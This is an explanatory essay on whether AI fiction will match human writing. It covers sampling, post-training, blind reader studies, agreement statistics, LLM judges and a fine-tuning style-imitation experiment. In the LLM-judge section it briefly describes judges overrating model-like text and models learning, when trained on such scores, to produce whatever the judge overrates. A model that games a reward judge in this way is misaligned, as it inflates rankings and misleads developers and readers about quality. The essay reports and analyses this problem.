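# Whether AI writing will match or surpass human writing by 2036, and what would follow

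## What "matching human writing" can mean, and how a language model writes

AI writing is text produced by a large language model, a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of human text to continue any passage it is given. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used language models for emails and essays, and increasingly for stories, poems and entire novels. Professional writers worry about whether AI writing will match or surpass human writing between December 2026 and 2036. About half of the 258 published novelists Clementine Collett surveyed in 2025 thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely (University of Cambridge, *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*).

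A yes or no is premature until somebody says what "match" means. The word covers at least four different claims, and a person can sensibly believe some of them and reject the rest. Each sets its own threshold:

1. Readers cannot tell the difference. Give a few hundred people a stack of unlabelled short stories, half of them by human writers, and ask them to sort the stack. If they get about half right, which is what tossing a coin would give, the AI stories have reached this threshold.
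2. General readers prefer the AI text. General readers have no special training in writing. The test is a blind comparison, in which they choose between texts without knowing who or what wrote them, and the AI text has to win more than half the time. A New York Times quiz came out this way for short passages: more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.
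3. Trained readers prefer it to skilled writers' work. Trained readers have professional or graduate training in writing, such as a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). Suppose the editors of a literary magazine read unlabelled submissions and, issue after issue, picked the machine's stories over those of established contributors. That would count.
4. AI produces whole books that rank with the best human ones. The journalist Ian Leslie, in *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, imagined the Booker Prize ceremony of 2040, at which the judges discover that a novel submitted under a pseudonym came from a machine. One such prize could be a fluke of one panel. Several shortlisted books in a few years would be hard to explain away.

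Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. General readers may immediately recognise a text as machine-written and still like it. Passing for human is a modest achievement, because so much human writing is dull. Comparing single pages cannot show whether a plot holds together over three hundred pages.

### How a language model produces prose

A language model builds a text one small piece, called a token, at a time. Given an opening, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A token may be a word or only part of one, which is why a model sometimes makes up new words, as Wolfram (2023) points out in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*

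A language model that always picks the most likely next word can miss a more likely phrase. Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a tutorial from a company that distributes open models, shows this with a toy example. After the word "The", the model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "car" 0.1. Picking the most likely word each time gives "nice" and then "woman", which has a probability of 0.4 after "The nice", so the probability of "The nice woman" is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But after "The dog", the model gives "has" a probability of 0.9, so the probability of "The dog has" is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

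Always picking the most probable word also produces bad prose. When Hugging Face used this method to have an early model, GPT-2, continue a sentence about walking a cute dog, the model produced a line of doubt about ever walking the dog again, then repeated it. So programs usually sample, which means they draw the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities. Out of ten texts that open with "The", about five would continue with "nice", four with "dog" and one with "car". This is why the same request yields a different story each time.

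Sampling can also go wrong in the other direction, since a long run of unlikely words turns into nonsense. The usual way to control this is a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.6 "nice" rises from 0.50 to about 0.57, "dog" slips to 0.39 and "car" drops to 0.04. As T approaches zero, the probability of "nice" approaches 1. Another method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities together pass a cut-off such as 0.92 and draws only from that group. Wolfram reports that a temperature of 0.8 seems to work best for essays, and says that no theory explains why.

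A language model cannot get these probabilities by counting how often each sequence of words appears in existing text. Wolfram calculates that about 40,000 common English words can form 1.6 billion pairs and some 60 trillion triples, while the web holds perhaps a few hundred billion words and digitised books another hundred billion. There are more possible twenty-word sequences than particles in the universe. The model therefore has to estimate the probability of sequences nobody has written. It learns to do this in pre-training, when an automatic procedure shows it huge numbers of documents and adjusts its billions of internal numbers until it predicts their continuations well.

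Leslie wrote the Booker scene partly to argue against it, and one of the arguments is that language models are "a giant rear-view mirror", able only to recombine what people have already written. The counting problem partly weakens this argument, because nearly every long sentence a model produces is new in the trivial sense that it appears nowhere in the training text. The mechanism does not determine whether a sentence is new in a way worth reading, so we have to look at how readers respond.

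To predict the next word of a story well, a language model needs some working representation of what the characters want and know. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to reflect what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. A model that writes one word at a time can also look ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers looked inside a model as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, but they found the concept "rabbit" active before that line had begun. When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they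 inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. This experiment involved only a couplet, and planning a novel is far more complex.

A model fresh from pre-training, called a base model, continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer requests. Few members of the public ever use one. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on dialogues between a user and a helpful character and adjust it so that the character's replies come closer to what they, or the people rating the replies, prefer. This affects literary quality because the preferred reply is generally clear, safe and agreeable. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional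 Writers*, and Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured predictability and found that post-training makes models' fiction more predictable. So some of what people recognise as the sound of AI may come from a particular kind of training, which developers could change.

There are two main ways to change a finished model's voice. Prompting means giving the model instructions and examples without changing the model itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who wanted imitations of fifty acclaimed authors, wrote prompts containing twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and an outline of the new passage. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen texts, which changes its probabilities. The researchers bought the complete works of thirty living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had a model describe what happens in each. For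 each author, they then trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. The computing cost a median of $81 per author. Trained readers had strongly preferred human excerpts to the prompted ones, but they preferred the fine-tuned excerpts to the human ones.

By 2026 there was often a third layer around the model, software that splits a long writing job into steps. Chakrabarty and colleagues had noted in 2025 that a model could not, unaided, keep plot, theme and quality together over thousands of words, though they thought it was only a matter of time before one could. Splitting the job up gets round this limit. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind tool that first plans a story's scenes, then divides each scene into beats (a few lines in which something dramatically significant happens), and only then writes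 the script. More elaborate versions of the tool generate several candidates at each stage, have a language model list their strengths and faults, and keep the best. AI writing can therefore involve anything from a single request to hundreds of calls to a model with a person revising the plan in between, and comparisons that test only single requests may reveal little about the other methods.

### Whose writing sets the standard

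"Human writing" is at least as vague as "match". The average adult seldom writes fiction, and current models probably write a better short story than most people would if asked. Working professionals are a higher and much more varied standard, including advertising copywriters, reporters and romance novelists; respondents to the Cambridge survey thought genre authors were the most exposed to AI. MFA-trained writers are a higher standard still, and researchers like to use them because they are skilled, easy to identify and willing to write to order. "Human writing" can also mean the work of canonical authors, whom later writers imitate.

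The same AI text can surpass one of these groups and fall well short of another. Sui compared models' continuations of stories with what the human authors had written next, using fiction from *The New Yorker* and stories that skilled writers had drafted in workshops. The human writers were less predictable in both collections, but the gap was notably wider for *The New Yorker*. The models would therefore have seemed closer to human writing if Sui had used only the workshop stories.

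In the Chakrabarty experiment, models and human writers both imitated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and the models' imitations were compared with the human imitations, not with the famous authors' own writing. The human competitors were 28 writers affiliated with leading American MFA programmes, who received $75 an excerpt and as much time as they wanted. Mirowski and colleagues add that writers tend to find style imitation contrived, since they mostly aim at a voice of their own, and this may have handicapped the human side. Still, the writers were not weak opponents, and several have since won prestigious fellowships or signed with major publishers.

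Studies that compare AI and human writing involve separate choices of human writers and judges, and either choice can change the result. A claim such as "AI now beats human writers" doesn't specify the writers, the readers, the length of the text or the method used to get text from the model.

### From 2023 to late 2026

Poets were early to use language models. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a 2021 Slovak poetry collection that won a national prize. Two people made it with GPT-2, which they had trained on 2,108 Slovak works. Book-length prose came later. In May 2023 the audio publisher Pushkin Industries released *Death of an Author*, a murder mystery that it described as 95% machine-written. The novelist Stephen Marche wrote the remaining 5% and supplied the outline and the prompts. In *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (The Atlantic, 2023), Marche recalled finding very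 little difference between the free version of ChatGPT and the paid one with the more advanced GPT-4. A review in the NZ Herald called the book "arguably the first halfway readable AI novel".

Later in 2023, by Yu's account, a story that AI had generated over 66 rounds of prompting shared second prize in a Chinese science fiction contest whose judges did not know of the experiment. Of roughly 200 entries, 90 won something. In 2024 Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prominent literary awards, with a 143-page novel. Kudan later estimated that ChatGPT had a part in about one page. In 2025 a Japanese web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' award in a fantasy competition. Its author said that AI had made most of it. The Chakrabarty study, with its fine-tuned imitations, appeared that October.

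By 2026 AI assistance in fiction had become common. The Hoshi award, a Japanese short-story prize that permits AI, received 2,107 entries that year and classed 491 of them as partly AI-created. *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that Coral Hart, a South African romance author, had published about 370 books since February 2025, roughly one every other day. Hart uses ChatGPT for dialogue and Grok for sex scenes, and she also uses Claude. She says that with recent models, "I can now draft the whole book in one sequence," which Marche's method in 2023 did not allow.

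## How the quality of writing is judged

One could judge the quality of Hart's 370 romances by looking up their sales, asking creative-writing teachers to read a few, or having a language model grade them. These methods measure different things, so their results might well conflict without any of them being wrong. Much of the disagreement about AI writing comes from using different measures in this way.

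### Paired blind choice

In a paired blind choice, a reader sees two texts written to the same brief, one by a person and one by a model, and picks the better one. Chakrabarty and colleagues used this method in a style-imitation experiment. To judge quality, readers saw only the two excerpts and chose the one that was better written overall. To judge style, they also saw a passage by the imitated author and chose the excerpt that better captured that author's voice. The excerpts appeared in random order. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded anyone who spent under thirty seconds on a pair or used AI to write the justification.

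The result is a win rate, though papers often report an odds ratio, which looks more dramatic. If the AI text wins 57% of the time, its odds of winning are 57 to 43, or 1.33, and the human text's are 43 to 57, or 0.75. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.82 for general readers judging the quality of prompted AI text, which means the AI text won roughly 57% of the comparisons.

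A forced choice between two texts is quick to make, but it doesn't show how much better the preferred text is or whether either is good. Win rates from different studies also aren't directly comparable, because the studies compare AI with different human writers.

### How far judges agree

A win rate does not show whether the readers agreed with one another. The usual measure of that is kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing alone would produce:

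kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how often readers agreed when judging the quality of prompted AI text against human text. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among trained ones. Two people who choose between two texts by tossing coins will agree half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. A kappa of 0.08 therefore means that two readers agree on 54 pairs out of 100, since (0.54 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.08, and a kappa of 0.41 means that they agree on about 70.

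The general readers leaned towards the AI text overall, even though they agreed little about individual pairs. An AI win rate of 57% could arise because all readers chose the AI text in 57 pairs out of 100 and the human text in the other 43, which would make kappa 1, or because 57 readers out of 100 chose the AI text in every pair, which would make kappa about 0. A kappa of 0.08 means that the general readers were much closer to the second case, though the pairs did not all lean the same way. In perhaps three pairs out of ten, most general readers would have preferred the human text. The overall lean towards AI is well established, because it rests on 150 pairs with 19 general readers each, and the study's margin of error puts the win rate between about 55% and 59%. Readers who clicked at random would have pulled the win rate towards 50%, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the lean.

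Low agreement between readers limits what we can conclude about a particular text. Suppose, as a simplification, that every pair of texts has a favourite and that all readers in a group are equally likely to pick it. A kappa of 0.41 then means that a trained reader picks the favourite about 82% of the time, and a kappa of 0.08 means that a general reader picks it about 64% of the time. A majority of three trained readers would pick the favourite in about 91% of pairs, and it would take around nineteen general readers to match that.

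Kappa also does not show why readers disagree. They may have different tastes, the texts may be nearly equal, or some readers may not be paying attention. Kappa can change with the texts being compared, even when the judges stay the same. When the same trained readers compared human excerpts with fine-tuned AI ones, their kappa for quality rose to 0.67, meaning they agreed on about five pairs in six.

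### Rating scales

A rating scale asks the judge to mark one text at a time, often on several qualities. Unlike a paired choice, it can show that both texts are mediocre, but people use scales differently. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) pooled five collections of human judgments on AI and human stories, four of which used scales of five, seven or ten points. It rescaled each reader's marks so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A 4 becomes 0.5 if the reader's marks run from 3 to 5, and 0.75 if they run from 1 to 5. This removes the difference between generous and harsh markers, but it also removes any sign that a reader thought the whole batch was poor.

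The wording of a scale matters too. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and nine students scored 300-word science fiction stories from 0 to 5 on qualities such as character depth. A 0 meant possible plagiarism and poor quality, and a 5 meant highly creative work of good quality, so a polished story with a stale idea had no obvious score.

### Checklists from the writing classroom

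Judges can assess writing with a checklist of narrow yes-or-no questions instead of a general impression. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight people, including creative-writing lecturers, MFA students and a screenwriter, how they would recognise creative fiction. The researchers merged the 126 suggestions into 14 questions. One is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story has a subtext as well as a surface. Ten other experts applied the questions to 48 short stories, with three experts judging each story. Stories from *The New Yorker* passed an average of 11.9 of the 14 questions.

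The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, with an average kappa of 0.41. Surprisingly, they agreed much more about subtext (0.66) than about whether the story formed a coherent whole (0.27), probably because the stories differed more in subtext and wide differences are easier to agree on. Experts found subtext in 89% of their readings of *New Yorker* stories and in at most 11% of their readings of any one model's. The best model's stories passed the coherence question 56% of the time, compared with 92% for the magazine's. The experts also agreed fairly well on total scores, with a correlation of 0.69 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so those who disagreed about which questions a story failed still tended to agree on how many it failed.

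A checklist reflects a particular taste. The eight people who suggested the criteria refined their suggestions with a *New Yorker* story in front of them, and all the human stories in the test came from *The New Yorker*. Even these stories passed the question on character development only 61% of the time. Characters who exist only to serve the plot count against a story on that question, so most fables would do badly on it. Every question is worth one point, so an excellent ending cannot make up for two small faults.

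### Language models as judges

Expert judgment is slow and expensive. In the checklist study, reading and assessing four stories took an expert at least two hours and cost $80. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that compares texts, rates them or fills in a checklist in place of people.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 that five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for prompts from the same forum. Without knowing where each story came from, 115 people and one LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, marked the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions of creativity. The judge marked each dimension in a separate session, so that a high mark for fluency would not raise the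 mark for originality. Some of the average marks were as follows.

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, AI stories | LLM judge, human stories | LLM judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
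| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets of stories about equally. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. The LLM judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven dimensions and gave every AI story full marks on six of them.

The human evidence for this result is somewhat weak. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the study could have missed a modest preference, and people's average ratings slightly favour the AI stories on ten of the eleven dimensions. Also, 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers who could choose to read in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some raters may have been comparing AI stories with human plots in AI prose. The judge arguably exaggerated people's slight leanings on every dimension except surprise, where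 it reversed them.

The stronger evidence against the judge comes from the human stories alone, where favouritism towards AI cannot explain the results. The judge's ranking of these stories hardly matched people's. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, the match was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Having two ratings per story would make any comparison less precise, but the marks also reflected different qualities. People's creativity marks tracked novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's most closely tracked elaboration, the amount of detail.

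Models newer than Llama 3.3 have a similar bias. For *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from good academic papers, had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements, and used the same two models as judges. When asked which version was better, the judges preferred the model's text to the expert's between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they scored each version against a list of criteria that a model had drawn up for that section, the model's text won every time. The criteria listed whatever the paper contained, so sections that retold the whole paper scored higher, and sections whose authors had chosen what to leave out scored lower.

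This is a problem for leaderboards, which rank models by score. If the judge gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, a model can climb the ranking, and even pass the human reference texts, without any reader liking its work more. A judge that gives five companies' models full marks for originality cannot rank them on it. The problem gets worse when developers use a judge's scores as the reward in post-training, because the model then learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Adding more judges may not help. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark for model writing, found that judges from different companies agreed closely with one another, while two of the five agreed very poorly with human experts.

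A good reply is that the instructions are at fault, not the models' ability to judge. Li and colleagues used one model to draw up the judging criteria and a second to revise the first one's instructions over several rounds, aiming each time to raise the scores of expert human sections relative to model-written ones. On papers not used in this process, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and that of the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised criteria rewarded economy and selection. When the researchers then trained a small model to satisfy criteria of this kind, they preferred its paper sections to the untrained version's by 16 to 2 in a blind test, and its story continuations by 19 to 1.

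These tests were small, and the researchers were judging their own method. More seriously, they built the new criteria on the assumption that the human text is better. Such a judge may help improve a model, but it cannot show that AI has overtaken human writers, since it learned to score human writing higher. The criteria are also unstable. With the human original fixed at 10, GPT-5.6 scored 8.5 on one round's criteria and 11.5 on the next round's.

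LLM judges appear more reliable when they compare AI texts with other AI texts. Mirowski and colleagues drew up 63 guidelines from fiction-writing textbooks and the 14-question checklist, and the resulting judge's preferences between machine-written screenplays had a correlation of 0.83 with people's. That is impressive given that the people's agreement with one another had a kappa of only 0.46. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that LLM ratings match human judgment well for ranking whole systems but only moderately or weakly for single stories. *RAVEL* (2026) checked a judge against 36 people with backgrounds in writing and found that nothing improved the judge's performance as much as showing it a good reference text. So an LLM judge can probably tell which of two story generators is better, but it is least reliable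 for the comparison that matters here, between AI and skilled human writers.

### Sales and prizes

Book buyers spend their own money without being asked to judge anything, and some of them read to the end. Sales therefore reflect things that laboratory tests don't measure, including whether readers come back for the next book. But sales also depend on the cover, the marketing, the author's fame and the price, so a cheap book may sell well only because it is cheap. People also make their first purchase before they have read the book.

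Prize juries can compare whole works with many rivals. But they announce only a winner or a shortlist, not a margin of victory, and a prize means less when a contest gives out as many as the Chinese one that honoured an AI story. The books that sell best are also not necessarily the ones that win prizes. Marco and colleagues cite research that distinguishes canonical literature from bestsellers by measurable features, such as how much the emotional tone varies.

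### Which qualities ought to count

Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about what makes writing good. Marco and colleagues built a statistical model for each of 101 readers to find which features of a text predicted that person's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly general readers, favoured rich vocabulary and elaborate sentences, provided that the text stayed easy to read. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to thematic variety, sentence rhythm and shifts of feeling. Literature students were spread across both groups. Some of the difference may come from the stories, because the critics and general readers judged different ones, and a feature can predict a person's preferences only if it varies among the stories they read. Still, the split is a plausible reason why two careful studies can reach opposite conclusions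 about AI writing.

Most methods of judging writing detect ease of reading. It affects which of two texts general readers prefer, many rating scales include it as a separate item, and LLM judges reward it heavily. Critics, however, tend to treat it as a minimum requirement. Some of the writers who tried the Fabula storytelling tool wanted less smoothness, and one asked for an "absurdity dial". Mirowski and colleagues concede that their judge, which rewards consistency, may filter out oddities that experienced writers find useful.

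Originality is harder to measure because it depends on what else exists. A reader who knows little science fiction may find a stale idea fresh, and anyone marking one story at a time will miss that a hundred others share its plot. Experts working through a checklist do better, and their agreement on whether a story offered a new idea was 0.66, as high as for subtext. Subtext takes slow reading, so quick comparisons and LLM judges are poor tests of it.

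Paired choice works well for testing whether a text has a particular author's voice, because readers can compare it with the author's own prose. Trained readers judging prompted imitations agreed with a kappa of 0.58. Nobody has a similar test for whether a writer has a new voice worth hearing, because there is no original to compare it with. Critics and prize juries make that judgment, often over several books.

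The blind tests above cannot measure the effect of a whole book, because they used texts of a few hundred to about two thousand words. At the pace of the checklist study, one expert would need about thirty hours to assess an 80,000-word novel, at a cost of more than $1,100. Sales, reviews and prizes are almost the only evidence available for whole books.

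## Blind comparisons judged by trained writers

Until 2025, trained readers had little trouble choosing between professional stories and the output of a prompted model. On the 14-question checklist, stories from *The New Yorker* passed an average of 11.9 questions, while the chatbots' stories passed about one to four, according to the summary in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). Mirowski and colleagues report that writers who tried models as writing partners also complained of repetition, clichés and stock tropes, too little nuance and symbolism, and predictable endings with a moral attached.

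Editors at a famous magazine had already selected the human stories in the checklist study, while the AI stories came from general-purpose assistants. The comparison showed that prompting alone did not produce good literary fiction. It could not show whether the weakness came from language models themselves or from the polite voice that post-training gives them, because nobody had retrained the models. Chakrabarty and colleagues did retrain a model for their style-imitation experiment, which they later enlarged.

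### Prompting against fine-tuning

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the fifty authors and described each one's style. For each author, three of the 28 MFA writers wrote a passage of up to 450 words, which gave 150 human passages. In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the writers, and the researchers paired each human passage with one from a model. In the fine-tuning condition, which covered thirty living authors, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned for each author wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human ones. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. Three writers and about twenty general readers judged each pair. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand.

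Fine-tuning reversed the judgments on one scene from Tony Tulathimutte's *Rejection*. In it, a man called Kant comes out to his family and friends by email, and they respond with mild goodwill instead of the drama he had braced for. Three trained readers all preferred an MFA writer's version to one by prompted GPT-4o. They disliked the model's similes, including one about an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and a last line that explained what was already clear. When trained readers compared the same human passage with the fine-tuned model's, all three chose the model's. It described the replies as "a turbocharged Like button", and the readers praised its distinctive voice. One of them found the human version distant and expository.

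Across all the pairs, the AI text's win rates were as follows.

| AI text | Question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted (three models) | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted (three models) | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

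The prompting average combines models that performed very differently. On quality, trained readers chose the passages by GPT-4o and Gemini 19% of the time, and Claude's 43% of the time. The margin of error for Claude's figure runs from 33% to 54%, which includes an even split, so one model from 2024 was not clearly worse than the MFA writers even without special training.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results mainly as odds ratios, and they describe the ratio of 8.16 for style as an eight-fold preference for AI. Most people would take this to mean that trained readers picked the AI passage eight times for every time they picked the human one. They actually picked it not quite three times. Because an odds ratio divides the AI text's odds of winning by the human text's, it squares the preference. If p is the AI text's win rate:

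odds ratio (OR) = (p ÷ (1 − p))², so p = √OR ÷ (1 + √OR)

The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, and 2.86 ÷ 3.86 is 0.74, or 74%. The same calculation converts the trained readers' odds ratio for quality, 1.87, to 58%, and the general readers' ratios of 16.65 for style and 5.42 for quality to 80% and 70%. All four results match the win probabilities in the researchers' supplement. Taking the square root also reduces the "six- to eight-fold" preference they report for human writing over prompted AI to about two and a half to one.

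The figures in a companion paper on the same experiment are exaggerated in a different way. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, and preferred AI in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. Each case was decided by a majority of three readers, which makes a preference look stronger than it is among individual readers. If three independent readers each have a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two will choose it about 82% of the time.

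### How firm the trained readers' verdict is

The 58% in the table is the best available evidence on whether trained readers prefer AI text to skilled writers' work, but it is the least certain of the four fine-tuning results. It comes from 270 judgments, with a published margin of error of 52% to 64%. That margin accounts for each reader judging many pairs, but not for three readers judging each pair and mostly agreeing. Their kappa of 0.67 implies that they were unanimous on roughly three pairs in four, so the second and third votes on a pair added little information. A rough correction widens the margin to about 49% to 67%, which includes an even split. It would widen further if the calculation also accounted for each of the thirty AI passages appearing in three pairs.

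The same correction hardly affects the other results. Trained readers still prefer the fine-tuned text on style about two-thirds of the time or more, and general readers still prefer it on quality well over half the time. So fine-tuning took GPT-4o from clearly worse than MFA writers, as judged by their peers, to about level with them and possibly a little ahead.

The AI and human passages were about level on average, but the trained readers usually had a clear favourite within each pair. Most of them chose the AI passage in 56 of the 90 pairs and the human passage in the other 34.

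The larger sample of general readers also changed one conclusion. In an earlier round with 131 of them, Chakrabarty and Dhillon reported no significant difference between general and trained readers' preferences after the models were fine-tuned. With 516 general readers the difference was clear, with general readers preferring the AI writing on quality 70% of the time and trained readers 58%. Both groups favoured AI writing more after fine-tuning than before.

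The AI passage won on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28, with median win rates of 83% and 67%. On quality, the rates ran from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed. On style, they ran from 18% for Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgments for each author, so these figures are weak evidence of expert opinion. All 72 judgments also concerned the same AI passage, so Tulathimutte's 18% may mean that his voice is hard to imitate, or that the model produced one poor imitation and would have done better on another attempt.

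Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, favours the explanation that Tulathimutte's voice is hard to imitate. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, he says that Tulathimutte's transgressive humour, internet slang and sharp changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them generic. He also suggests that the model had too little to learn from, since Tulathimutte has published only two books. The experiment gives this second explanation little support. The training text ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tulathimutte to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk, and its size had practically no relation to the win rate on style or quality, so writers can't count on a small body of work to protect them from imitation.

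### Clichés and the detector

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the disappearance of clichés and similar mannerisms. To count clichés, they had Claude Opus 4.1 list the stock phrases in each passage. Two of the researchers then checked the lists separately and kept only the phrases both accepted. A passage's cliché density was the percentage of its words in these phrases. Passages with a higher density tended to get higher scores from Pangram, an AI detector, with a correlation of 0.60.

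The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, 3% of the fine-tuned passages (one out of thirty), and none of the human ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning removed the patterns that these programs use to identify machine writing.

It is less clear that trained readers had objected to the clichés. In the researchers' statistical model, cliché density accounts for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detector score and trained readers' preferences. All three tested text features together account for about 25%, so most of what put readers off must have been something else. The link itself is also hard to interpret. Pangram separated prompted AI text from human text almost perfectly, so its score was little more than a label for which passage came from a machine. In these data, saying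 that readers disliked detectable passages is nearly the same as saying that they preferred the human ones. After fine-tuning, the share explained by clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero, but only one AI passage was flagged, so there was hardly any link left to explain.

The readers' written reasons are more informative. Trained readers averaged 126 words per judgment, against 79 for general readers, and cited particular lines. In the prompted passages they repeatedly objected to overwrought figurative language and to narrators who spelled out what the reader should conclude. In its version of a Junot Díaz scene, prompted Gemini compared a cheating fiancé's remorse to a suffocating blanket and then listed the virtues of the woman he had betrayed. A trained reader complained that it "tells us basically exactly what conclusions to draw". General readers more often praised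 a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One of them, comparing imitations of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences, asked why the sentences in one were so "unbearably long".

### Objections to the design

The human writers were imitating other authors, which is not what writers train to do. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that imitation has been part of learning to write since classical rhetoric, that young writers borrow voices all the time, and that the participants could choose which authors to imitate. They also argue that turning a description of a scene into prose requires choices about words, syntax and point of view. These arguments defend the style results well but the quality results less well, because readers never saw what these writers could do in their own voices. The researchers also acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics.

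Both sides worked from a detailed description of a scene in a published book, so neither had to invent characters or events, and the experiment did not test whether a model can think of something worth writing about. The two sides also prepared differently. The fine-tuned models had practised this exact task, since their training consisted of turning such descriptions back into the author's prose. The researchers removed the test scene from the training material but not the rest of its book, so the model that wrote Kant's email had trained on the remainder of *Rejection*. The instructions gave the human writers twenty excerpts from the author's work. When the researchers checked for copying, they found no verbatim overlap with the original scenes, and phrases from the author's other books made up between 0 and about 10% of the words in each AI passage.

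The AI passages also had the advantage of being edited. Fine-tuned models sometimes make grammatical slips, so the researchers had ordinary GPT-4o correct errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies before anyone judged the passages. Nothing suggests that the human passages had a copy editor, and the MFA version of Kant's email misspells "fantasizing". The instructions told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when judging quality, so the corrections probably helped the AI passages.

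The task paid $75 and had no deadline, but one writer said in a later interview that they had treated it as paid labour and felt short of time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that the best artistic work usually comes from a writer's own motivation, and that it is unclear whether money improved the passages. They also wanted more writers, but some refused to work with AI researchers.

The researchers left the famous authors' own prose out of the comparison because readers might have recognised it or found it online, so the results do not show that readers prefer the model to Han Kang.

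Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer has to sustain over a whole book, and that people already build novels out of short passages generated by models. Dhillon told the University of Michigan that he was fairly confident the style results would carry over to longer work. He was less sure about plot, pacing and consistency over tens of thousands of words, and expected models to sustain a convincing voice before they could write a strong novel unaided. According to the companion paper, the experiment supports no conclusions about long texts.

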